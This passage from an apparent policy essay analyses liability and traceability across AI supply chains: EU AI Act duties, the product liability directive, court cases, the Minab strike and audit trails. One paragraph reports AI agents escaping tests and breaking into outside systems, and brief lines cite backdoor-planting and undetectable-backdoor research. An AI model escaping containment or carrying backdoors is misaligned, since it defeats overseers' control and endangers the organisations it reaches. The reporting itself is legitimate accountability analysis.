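The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and make sure people can oversee the system. It must also have the system assessed before selling it, and correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign people with the right training, authority and support to oversee it. A hospital that left its doctors no time to read the notes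 would arguably break this last rule.

A scribe is not obviously high-risk under the Act. An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. A scribe that only writes notes may not count as a medical device, and the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes ranking emergency patients by urgency but not writing clinical notes. A seller can therefore avoid most of the Act's duties by claiming only that its product writes notes, even though a false note can hurt a patient however the product is described.

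### When a customer becomes the provider

A company further down the chain can take over the provider's duties. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the Irish hospital set up its scribe to rank emergency patients, the scribe would become a high-risk system and the hospital would replace the seller as its provider.

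The seller would still have to help. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a seller is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the manual could therefore leave the hospital with all of the provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them. This is fair to the seller, because the hospital chose to ignore that sentence, but it doesn't help the patients.

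Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A seller that builds a high-risk scribe on a downloaded Chinese model would therefore seem to need a written agreement with a developer it has never dealt with, and the text includes no procedure for getting one.

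CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, observes that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest. The scribe's cloud host and fine-tuning company are both plainly suppliers. It is less clear whether the data supplier, which deals only with other suppliers, owes the seller anything.

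### What the base-model developer must pass on

Developers of general-purpose models have their own duties, whether or not anyone uses the models for something high-risk. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations.

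Annex XII sets the minimum. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs. It also covers the technical means needed to build the model into a product, and the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. It doesn't list test results. This information would answer some of the hospital's questions, but it goes to the seller. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

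A company that fine-tunes a model can become the provider of a general-purpose model too. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. The company's duties then cover only its modification. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

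Few companies that fine-tune a model come near the threshold. Training takes roughly 6*ND* calculations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Suppose a base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a company fine-tunes all of its weights on 100,000 consultations of 2,000 tokens each, or 200 million tokens. *N* is the same in both runs, so the fine-tuning takes about 1/75,000 of the computation used to train the base model. The company would need 2.5 billion consultations to reach one third of that computation.

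The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork and is easy to apply if the original figure is known, but it is a poor measure of risk. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and fine-tuning a scribe on data that includes no retracted treatments could make it dangerous with almost no computing.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The Portuguese law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The later date covers medical devices, according to National Law Review. Article 25 belongs to the postponed chapter,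 so for now the seller and its suppliers owe each other only what their contracts require.

The duties of general-purpose model developers have applied since August 2025, though developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's bans on certain practices and most of its transparency rules also apply. One transparency rule, which the Omnibus had delayed until 2 December 2026, requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as artificial. The scribe's seller may now have to mark its notes, unless it can show that they do not substantially alter what the doctor said.

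The Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

In October the Commission's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from tests in the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still assessing the answers and might open formal investigations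 that month or in January.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. Whatever the outcome, the cases will not settle how the Act divides duties between a developer and the companies that build on its model, because they concern what two developers did in their own laboratories.

### A defective scribe

The patient has a better chance of compensation under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to a European Parliament summary, it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left the status of software uncertain. A scribe sold before that date stays under the old rules, but an update that substantially modifies it probably brings it under the new ones.

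Under the directive, the patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

Software now counts as a product, even if customers reach it only over the internet, but information does not. The seller might argue that a clinical note is information, but the patient's complaint would be about the software that wrote the note. The data supplier has a stronger argument, since a set of recordings looks much more like information than software.

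The patient can sue the seller as the manufacturer, and the seller is also liable for defective components that it built into the product. The patient can also sue the maker of a defective component if that component made the whole product defective. This maker could be the base-model developer or the fine-tuning company. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and any authorised representative in the EU are liable as well. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name any of these companies or its own supplier within a month of being asked.

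Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for defects in the software. A company whose product uses a free base model may therefore be unable to share liability with the model's supplier. The courts will have to settle whether a large technology company that gives away a model does so "outside the course of a commercial activity".

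Several of the excuses that companies in a chain tend to offer would fail against this patient:

- The seller warned doctors to check every note. A warning does not make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes use by people whose attention lapses.
- The doctor approved the note. A third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient.
- The fault arrived in a later update. The manufacturer remains liable for software updates within its control, including those it lets someone else supply.
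- The contract excludes liability. No contract can limit what the injured person may claim.

Unlike the seller, the base-model developer has a defence against liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the seller's instructions to the developer. If the model works well elsewhere and drops retractions only because the seller demanded very short notes, the developer would probably argue that the product's design caused the defect.

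All companies are also exempt from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that some backdoors are undetectable could make this defence unusually strong for an honest seller. However, member states may abolish the defence for certain products.

### Evidence and presumptions

A patient can rarely find out how an AI scribe works. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including by compiling new documents if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product is defective.

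The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The patient doesn't have to explain the model's inner workings to qualify. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

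The duty of disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a seller that never asked who fine-tuned its model has no answer to disclose. But the patient's difficulty would then be a reason for the court to presume a defect, and the seller would have no records to rebut it. This gives sellers a stronger reason to keep upstream records than any hospital questionnaire does.

### Who pays in the end

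Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards €100,000 and assigns 20% of the responsibility to the seller, 50% to the fine-tuning company and 30% to the base-model developer. The patient can demand all €100,000 from the seller, which must then try to recover €80,000 from the others. If the fine-tuning company has gone bankrupt, the other companies bear the loss and the patient is still paid. Joint liability also partly corrects the weak incentives in Holmström's model, because each company risks having to pay for the whole harm.

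The directive affects the scribe's six organisations in different ways:

| Organisation | AI Act | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Unclear | Perhaps none, if data counts as information |
| Base-model developer | Article 53 duties now; supplier's duties later if the scribe is high-risk | Component maker |
| Fine-tuning company | Supplier's duties later if the scribe is high-risk; model provider only above one third of the compute | Component maker |
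| Cloud host | Supplier's duties later if the scribe is high-risk | Possibly liable as provider of a connected service |
| Seller | Provider | Manufacturer |
| Hospital | Deployer | None, unless it modifies the scribe substantially |

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. If the false note had led an insurer to refuse the patient cover but caused no injury, the patient would have no claim under the directive. The hospital could not claim for the cost of correcting its records either, because only natural persons can claim.

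The directive also doesn't help a patient who wants to sue the hospital for using the scribe carelessly. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, in some cases before the claimant had sued. It would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The proposal covered any damage that national law recognises, so it could have helped victims of discrimination by an AI system. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the ordinary rules of the 27 member states.

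A patient in England cannot use the new directive. English product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied without a physical object. The patient would more likely sue the hospital or the seller for negligence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that liability for a machine's failure then depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions the defendant took.

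### Workday as an employer's agent

American courts are deciding similar questions case by case. Derek Mobley, who had applied unsuccessfully for many jobs, sued Workday, a company whose software screens applicants for employers. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not one of the employers that rejected him, so it argued that the discrimination laws did not apply to it.

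In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of a discrimination case over an AI hiring tool to proceed. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that Workday could count as the employers' agent because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. In 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country.

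A ruling of 22 June 2026 went further by rejecting Workday's argument that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were. The judge held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. A claimant may therefore be able to sue one vendor instead of hundreds of employers.

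In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. In June a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so a company that tests its product through its lawyers may be able to keep the results from the people the product affects. EU courts have to respect legal privilege too, so the directive's disclosure rules might not have made Workday disclose that data either.

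The case would help the scribe's patient only by analogy. It depends on discrimination law and on the allegation that the software made the decision itself, whereas a scribe drafts a note for a doctor to approve. The analogy is closer if a product orders tests or assigns urgency without waiting for a doctor's approval.

### Character.AI and Google

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether liability can extend beyond the company that runs an AI product to those that helped develop its technology. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters. Garcia sued both the company that ran the app and Google, which she alleged had contributed to the underlying technology.

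In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, ruling that the app could count as a product for claims about its design and that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. American law generally holds a component maker liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in the integration.

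In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether Google was a component maker. The ruling is weak support for suing a developer that only sells access to thousands of customers, partly because Google had unusually close ties to the company it supplied. Google had employed Character.AI's founders and later rehired them.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 while facing lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to Character.AI's announcement.

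Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims share what remains after secured lenders have been paid. If $32 million remained for a hypothetical $320 million in claims, each claimant would get ten cents on the dollar. The halt does not usually protect other defendants, so someone with a good claim against Google could still pursue it and collect in full. Someone who could sue only the app's owner would get only the ten cents. Families who settled in January may already have received their money. A small seller of AI scribes could also run out of money, perhaps after a single serious fault had harmed patients in many hospitals.

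### California's AB 316 and the White House commitments

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. This deals with Nissenbaum's barrier of blaming the computer. It doesn't settle which of the developer, the modifier and the user should pay, because each may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to the fault of the others. The companies in the scribe's case could therefore still blame one another.

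The federal government has relied on promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

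An auditor is a forum in Bovens's sense because it can question a company and judge its answers. But each company hires its own auditor, and the commitments are voluntary and cover only the top of the supply chain. An auditor of the base-model developer might find that a model handles retractions badly, but the seller and the hospital would benefit only if someone told them.

### What contracts can still shift

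The EU directive prevents companies from contracting out of their liability to patients, so Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to revisit their supplier contracts and insurance. Companies can still use contracts to divide the cost among themselves.

Suppose the seller pays the base-model developer €60,000 a year under a standard contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. A court orders the seller to pay €400,000 for a fault that lay entirely in the base model. If the cap is valid, the seller recovers €60,000 and bears the other €340,000. The patient could sue the developer instead, but the contract may contain an indemnity, a promise by the seller to cover such claims, in which case the seller would bear that loss too. Whichever company the law allows the patient to sue, the contracts largely determine who bears the loss, at least until one of the companies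 goes bankrupt.

The directive expressly allows one such arrangement, in which a small software company and a manufacturer agree that the manufacturer will not try to recover compensation from the software company. This could protect the fine-tuning company if it is small enough. The rule is reasonable because such a company might otherwise be unable to supply anyone. The directive leaves recourse against larger suppliers to national law. A large developer needs protection much less, but it is in the best position to insist on it.

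The hospital should therefore check whether the contract would make the seller pay for a fault in the base model, and whether the seller could afford to. Proof of insurance may protect the hospital better than a generous indemnity from a company with few assets. The AI Office may eventually help with the wording, since Article 25 lets it publish free model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers.

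### Upstream or deployer?

Some people want the law to put more liability on the developers of base models. Rossini's "When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?" (*Just Security*, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, above all for these developers. Others would rather hold the deployer liable, because it decides what to use the system for. The choice depends partly on who can prevent the harm, who can insure against it and who has the money to pay.

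Risks are hard to prevent from either end of the supply chain because few organisations know enough about both the model and its use. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) adds that a small company selling directly to customers may lack the power or access to deal with every risk. Brown therefore recommends that information flow down the chain and that reports of problems flow back up to whoever can best fix them.

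Who can fix a fault most cheaply depends partly on how many products share it. Suppose the base-model developer can fix a fault for €1 million, while each seller can work around it for €10,000. If the fault affects 1,000 products, the workarounds would cost €10 million, so the developer should fix it. If it matters only to 20 sellers of medical scribes, the workarounds would cost €200,000, so the sellers should act instead. A general tendency to invent facts is a fault for the developer to fix. Missed retractions may be for the sellers to handle, even if the weakness began in the base model. Only the hospital can decide how long a doctor gets to read each note.

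Insurance makes a less clear case for either side. Hospitals and sellers already insure against injuries to patients, and insurers know a good deal about those risks. A base model is different because its failures can cause losses everywhere it is used at the same time. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a €100,000 loss. The expected total is €10 million whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, the actual total will usually be within about €2 million of that. If they all come from one faulty model, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a €1 billion loss. Moving liability to the developer doesn't remove that possible €1 billion loss, which the hospitals' insurers would otherwise face together, but it does put the risk in one place, where an insurer can see it and charge the developer for it. Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk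 altogether. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

The sale of Character.AI suggests that companies further upstream are better able to pay damages, but that alone is a poor reason to hold them liable. A developer that had to pay for every misuse of its model would charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones, and might refuse to serve hospitals at all. The hospital would also have less reason to give its doctors time to read the scribe's notes. If the hospital had to pay for everything instead, it could do little about a fault in the base model except stop using the scribe.

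So neither extreme is convincing, and the patient is least able to work out which stage failed. It makes more sense to let the patient claim compensation from the seller or the maker of a defective component, and let the companies divide the cost according to what each could have prevented. The new EU directive comes fairly close to this for physical injuries. Its main weakness is in how the companies divide the cost, because a developer with enough bargaining power can use a liability cap or an indemnity to shift it to a seller that could not have prevented the fault. Lawmakers could fix this by making such clauses unenforceable for faults that only the developer could have found and corrected.

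## Can a harm be traced to the organisation that caused it?

A law that makes the base-model developer pay for faults only it could have found will work only if someone can show where the fault arose. In the case of the patient who went without pain relief, investigators would start from one false line in a note. They would have to notice the harm, preserve the records, reproduce the note, find the stage that produced the error and divide the responsibility. No single organisation holds the evidence needed for all these steps.

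### From a false note to a faulty stage

The patient and the two doctors are best placed to notice the false injection in the note, but each could miss it. The patient remembers that the first doctor decided against the injection but may never read the note. The second doctor reads the note but wasn't at the consultation. The first doctor was there but approved the note in a hurry.

Even when someone does notice an error, on its own it looks like an ordinary slip. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital group whose AI assistant drafts visit notes. Several months after the launch, the group's safety office notices a cluster of patients whose follow-up for abnormal test results came late. A seller could spot such a cluster sooner than any one customer. If 20 hospitals each see five false treatments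 a month and report them, the seller could see 100.

The investigators then need to stop the evidence from disappearing. For the scribe, it is probably spread out like this:

| Evidence | Likely holder | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the consultation | Hospital or seller | They delete recordings to protect privacy |
| Draft note before the doctor's edits | Seller | The approved note replaces it |
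| Instructions and settings used that day | Seller | Nobody logs the changes |
| Exact version of the model | Cloud host or fine-tuning company | The log names only the service |
| Fine-tuning examples | Fine-tuning company | It deletes them after training |
| Old base model | Base-model developer | It has retired the model |

Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, configuration or later processing that shaped a particular result. A court may be able to order disclosure, but only of records that somebody kept. As soon as the hospital suspects a pattern, it should therefore ask every company it can identify to stop deleting records, even if it doesn't yet know who was at fault.

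Next, the investigators play the recording to the same version of the scribe, with the same instructions and settings. The cloud host or the base-model developer must still be able to run that version. One attempt is not enough, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the false injection appears in 3% of attempts, a single attempt will miss it 97% of the time, so a seller that gets a correct note from one rerun has shown very little. With 100 attempts, the chance of missing it every time falls to 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

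To find the stage at fault, the investigators can change one component at a time. Suppose the false injection appears in 30 of 100 attempts with the original scribe, but in only one of 100 when they replace the seller's instructions or, separately, when they restore the model from before fine-tuning. The error then comes from the combination of the instructions and the fine-tuning, and either company could have prevented it. The seller can test new instructions on its own, but only the fine-tuning company may be able to supply the earlier model, and it has little reason to help if the result might implicate it.

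### Bias in hiring systems

Discrimination is harder to trace than a false injection, because it usually shows up in the treatment of a whole group. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, studied this problem in AI systems that screen job applicants. They searched three academic databases, read policy and industry reports, and analysed how the EU AI Act, Colorado's AI law and New York City's Local Law 144 assign duties. They didn't test any hiring system, so their results explain why bias may go unmeasured but not how often this happens.

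An employer may use one company's software to extract information from CVs and another's to rank the applicants, then set its own cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that each part can look fair by itself while the whole system discriminates. They call this "evaluation convolution".

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, shows how this can happen. Under this rule, a process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The CV software passes 800 men and 680 women, so the women's rate is 85% of the men's. The ranking software then selects 400 of the remaining men (50%) and 289 of the remaining women (42.5%), so the women's rate is again 85% of the men's. Both products pass the test, but the combined process fails it because the women's overall rate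 is 72% of the men's.

An auditor could discover this by counting who applied and who got through, without looking inside either product, but may not get the numbers. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that recruitment platforms control much of the data on applicants and have no duty to share it. New York's law requires an audit of "the automated tool" but doesn't make clear whether that means one component or the whole system. The law puts all its duties on employers, and vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Studies cited in their paper found that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports, and that many of 116 filed audits lacked demographic data.

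Three problems remain after someone detects discrimination. It may be impossible to tell which component caused it ("attribution convolution"). The employer may have a legal duty to correct it but no power to change the vendor's model, while the vendor can't change the employer's settings ("remediation convolution"). Because responsibility is spread across companies, none of them has both the information and the control needed to make the whole system fair ("accountability convolution").

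Sharma and Molamohammadi illustrate all four with a fictional case. An employer licenses a screening platform that contains another company's matching model. Eighteen months into the contract, the platform's vendor buys that company, and the version in use no longer matches the original fairness documents. A recruiter later notices that the system is rejecting too many applicants from certain groups. Nobody can tell whether the problem began before the purchase, because the yearly audits examined each component separately. The vendor blames the employer's cut-off, the employer blames the model, and the vendor refuses a wider audit.

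Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that such systems would be hard to audit even if every company cooperated, since no single company sees enough. That seems too strong. They recommend that an outside auditor test the components separately and together, and cooperating companies could allow this. The obstacles in their fictional case are an outdated document, overly narrow audits and a vendor's refusal, and a better contract could have dealt with all three. But they acknowledge that nobody has tested their recommendations in practice.

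### The strike on a school in Minab

A company far upstream may not know whether its product played a part in a harm. On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. At least 120 children died, according to Amnesty International figures in The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The US military was using Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that uses Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools. According to the article, Anthropic's CEO does not know whether Claude was used in the strike.

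Press reports differ on how much AI mattered. In September, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

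Palantir's spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on Palantir's software for a check that Palantir didn't consider its job. The people who told Balayn and colleagues that safety was somebody else's problem had made a similar assumption.

An earlier report, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited sources who blamed people. It reported that people working from old information, without comparing new satellite photos with earlier ones, would probably not have questioned the site's military label. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reported that a chatbot like Claude had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the target. However, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call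 in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a person could have approved a recommendation that software had drawn from old data. The Pentagon had not published its findings as of 23 October.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the strike in a Bloomberg interview in June. *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played, but thought the principle that a human makes the final decision had been "obeyed here". The Next Web points out that it is difficult to know that the principle was obeyed without knowing how the model was used.

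Outsiders can't supply this missing information by testing Claude. In November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69% to 72% of simulated trials run by the company Vals AI. This is a reason to worry about using that model for targeting, but it is not evidence of what happened in February, because the trials were simulated and used a later model. An investigator would need the version, data and instructions that the military used.

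Anthropic might not have seen more of what its customers did even if it had taken more care. Armed forces have good reasons to keep their operations secret from suppliers, just as hospitals have good reasons to keep their patients' words private. An inquiry therefore can't count on the upstream company to have watched its customers. The customer has to keep the records and show them to someone entitled to see them.

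### What an audit trail would record

Ojewale and colleagues propose that every organisation in a chain keep an audit trail, a dated log that connects technical changes with the people who authorised them. Applied to the scribe, the logs would contain roughly the following:

- The base-model developer records the sources and licences of its data, how it filtered them, its training settings and test results, and who approved the release.
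- The fine-tuning company records which version of the base model it started from, which examples it used, who approved them and how it tested the result.
- The seller and the cloud host record which version ran when, with which instructions, settings and filters, and who was able to change them.
- The hospital records which clinics it approved, what it told doctors about checking notes, and how it handled each incident.

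Human decisions get their own entries. If the seller launched an update without the usual test, the log would contain a waiver with the name of the person who approved it, the reason and any conditions. An investigator could then ask that person to explain the decision.

Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, as in Liu and Sharma's training certificates. The hashes expose careless alterations but offer weaker protection against the log's owner, who could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or remove the most recent entries and leave a valid chain. Someone outside the company therefore needs to hold a copy of the latest hash, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest external time-stamping services for this. Even then, the hashes can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. Certificates like Liu and Sharma's could support the entries about training.

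A company could publish a signed pointer to a log entry, along with a few harmless details such as a version number and a file hash, without having to show other companies its full log. The hospital's record of the false note could point to the seller's settings for that day, which could point to the fine-tuning company's model. An investigator could confirm that the entries belonged together before asking a company to open the relevant part of its log.

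Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that this is feasible. It records training runs, test results and requests to a model, lets staff enter approvals and waivers, and checks the chain of hashes. Adding it to a training program takes a few lines of code. But they demonstrated it with example components, not in a trial across separate companies. Nobody has used such logs to solve a real incident, so it is unknown whether competitors would exchange pointers or keep the logs complete.

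Audit trails also show the order of events, but not what caused them. Suppose the seller shortened its notes on 3 March, the base-model developer updated its model on 4 March and the false treatments began on 5 March. The logs would show two possible causes. Investigators would still have to test the old and new versions of both the notes and the model to find out which change was responsible, but they would know from the logs which versions to request.

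### Provenance for AI agents

In a single task, an AI agent may use tools from several companies to search the web, run programs and send messages. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems need more than a log of events. They want records that let someone calculate each party's responsibility in time to stop the agent before it does harm.

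These records would include a map of how the models, tools and companies depend on one another. They would also include every step the agent takes, and what each company knew or should have known beforehand. Hu and colleagues measure a party's causal contribution as

κ = *P*(harm | what happened) − *P*(harm | the same events without that party's relevant decisions).

For example, if the chance of a false treatment is 4% with the fine-tuning company's choice of examples and would have been 1% without it, that company's κ is 0.03. Investigators can only estimate the second probability, because it describes something that never happened. One way to estimate it is to replay the task with one component changed.

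Hu and colleagues trained programs to watch an agent at work and warn that it was about to fail. The programs did much better than chance on all four existing sets of test tasks they were tried on, which included web navigation and customer service. One version sorts the agent's behaviour into a few states that a person can read. On the web tasks, clicking repeatedly without typing anything had a risk score of 0.52, and searching for the wrong thing had a score of 0.51.

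Predicting a failure is useful for stopping an agent in time, but it doesn't identify the cause. An agent that clicks on the same link six times may be stuck because of something that happened earlier. Hu and colleagues attribute the wrong searches to the developer of the search tool, who they say should have set clearer limits. That may be right, but it is their interpretation. They didn't test whether replacing the tool would stop the failures, and their study didn't involve a group of separate companies.

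### Dividing the blame

Suppose the investigators do establish exactly what went wrong with the scribe, and find three faults:

- The seller (A) left out a check that compares each note with the recording.
- The fine-tuning company (B) used no examples of retracted treatments, so the model ignores retractions.
- A company that designed the note's template (C) included a field for every treatment mentioned, with no way to mark one as cancelled.

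The false injection reaches the record if A is at fault and at least one of B and C is also at fault. In this case, all three are at fault.

Under a common test of causation, a fault caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Without A's fault, the check would have caught the error. Without B's fault, the template would still have produced the false injection, and without C's fault, the model would still have produced it. The test therefore identifies only A's fault as a cause, although A's omission would have been harmless if both B and C had done their work properly.

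Hu and colleagues' κ is a version of this test. It is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Hu and colleagues make responsibility proportional to κ for any party that could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and assign the rest to institutions such as regulators. A would therefore carry all the blame if it could have foreseen the harm. If it could not, the institutions would carry all of it, even if B and C had both known about their faults for years. C's share would also rise from zero to a half if B had corrected its fault, because C's fault would then have been necessary for the harm.

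The Shapley value avoids some of this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation, but it can divide a loss as well. Imagine that the faults join one at a time, and charge the whole harm to the fault that completes it. Then take the average over every possible order:

| Order of joining | Fault that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
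| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is two thirds. B and C get one sixth each. This seems more reasonable than holding A solely responsible, because B's and C's actions were each enough to cause the harm once A had failed.

Suppose the cloud host (D) was also at fault, because its software cut off the end of the recording, where the doctor ruled out the injection. Together with A's fault, this too would have been enough to cause the harm. The four faults can be ordered in 24 ways, and A's completes the harm in the 18 where it does not come first. A's share therefore rises to 18/24, or three quarters, and B, C and D get one twelfth each. With *n* interchangeable faults beside A's, A's share is *n*/(*n* + 1). A's share rises because another company was careless, although A did nothing different.

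The shares also depend on who counts as one company. If B buys C, as the vendor bought the model's developer in the fictional hiring case, only two parties remain, and the harm requires both, so each gets one half. The combined share of B and C rises from one third to one half, although their two faults are the same.

Investigators would also need to know which combinations of faults are enough to cause the harm. The number of possible combinations doubles with each organisation added, from eight for three organisations to 64 for the six behind the scribe. Some of those may be impossible to test because a company has retired its old model.

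Even with perfect information, the formula leaves out facts that many people would consider relevant to who should pay. It would give B and C equal shares even if B had discovered the missing retractions and hidden them, while C had followed the hospital's own specification. It also omits which company profited most and which could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

The right division also depends on what the payment is for. Suppose the harm costs €60,000, and A could have prevented it by spending €50,000 on the check. Under the original three-way division, A owes €40,000, so it saves €10,000 by leaving the check out. If the aim is to prevent harm, A's share is too small. If the aim is to make companies pay in proportion to their guilt, that share may be too large, since A may have had good reason to trust the other two. If the aim is to compensate the patient, the shares matter less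 than whether somebody can pay the full amount.

The companies could agree on a formula in their contracts before anything goes wrong. They would then avoid an argument about fairness afterwards, but they would still need the records to apply the formula.

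## What research on accountability is still needed?

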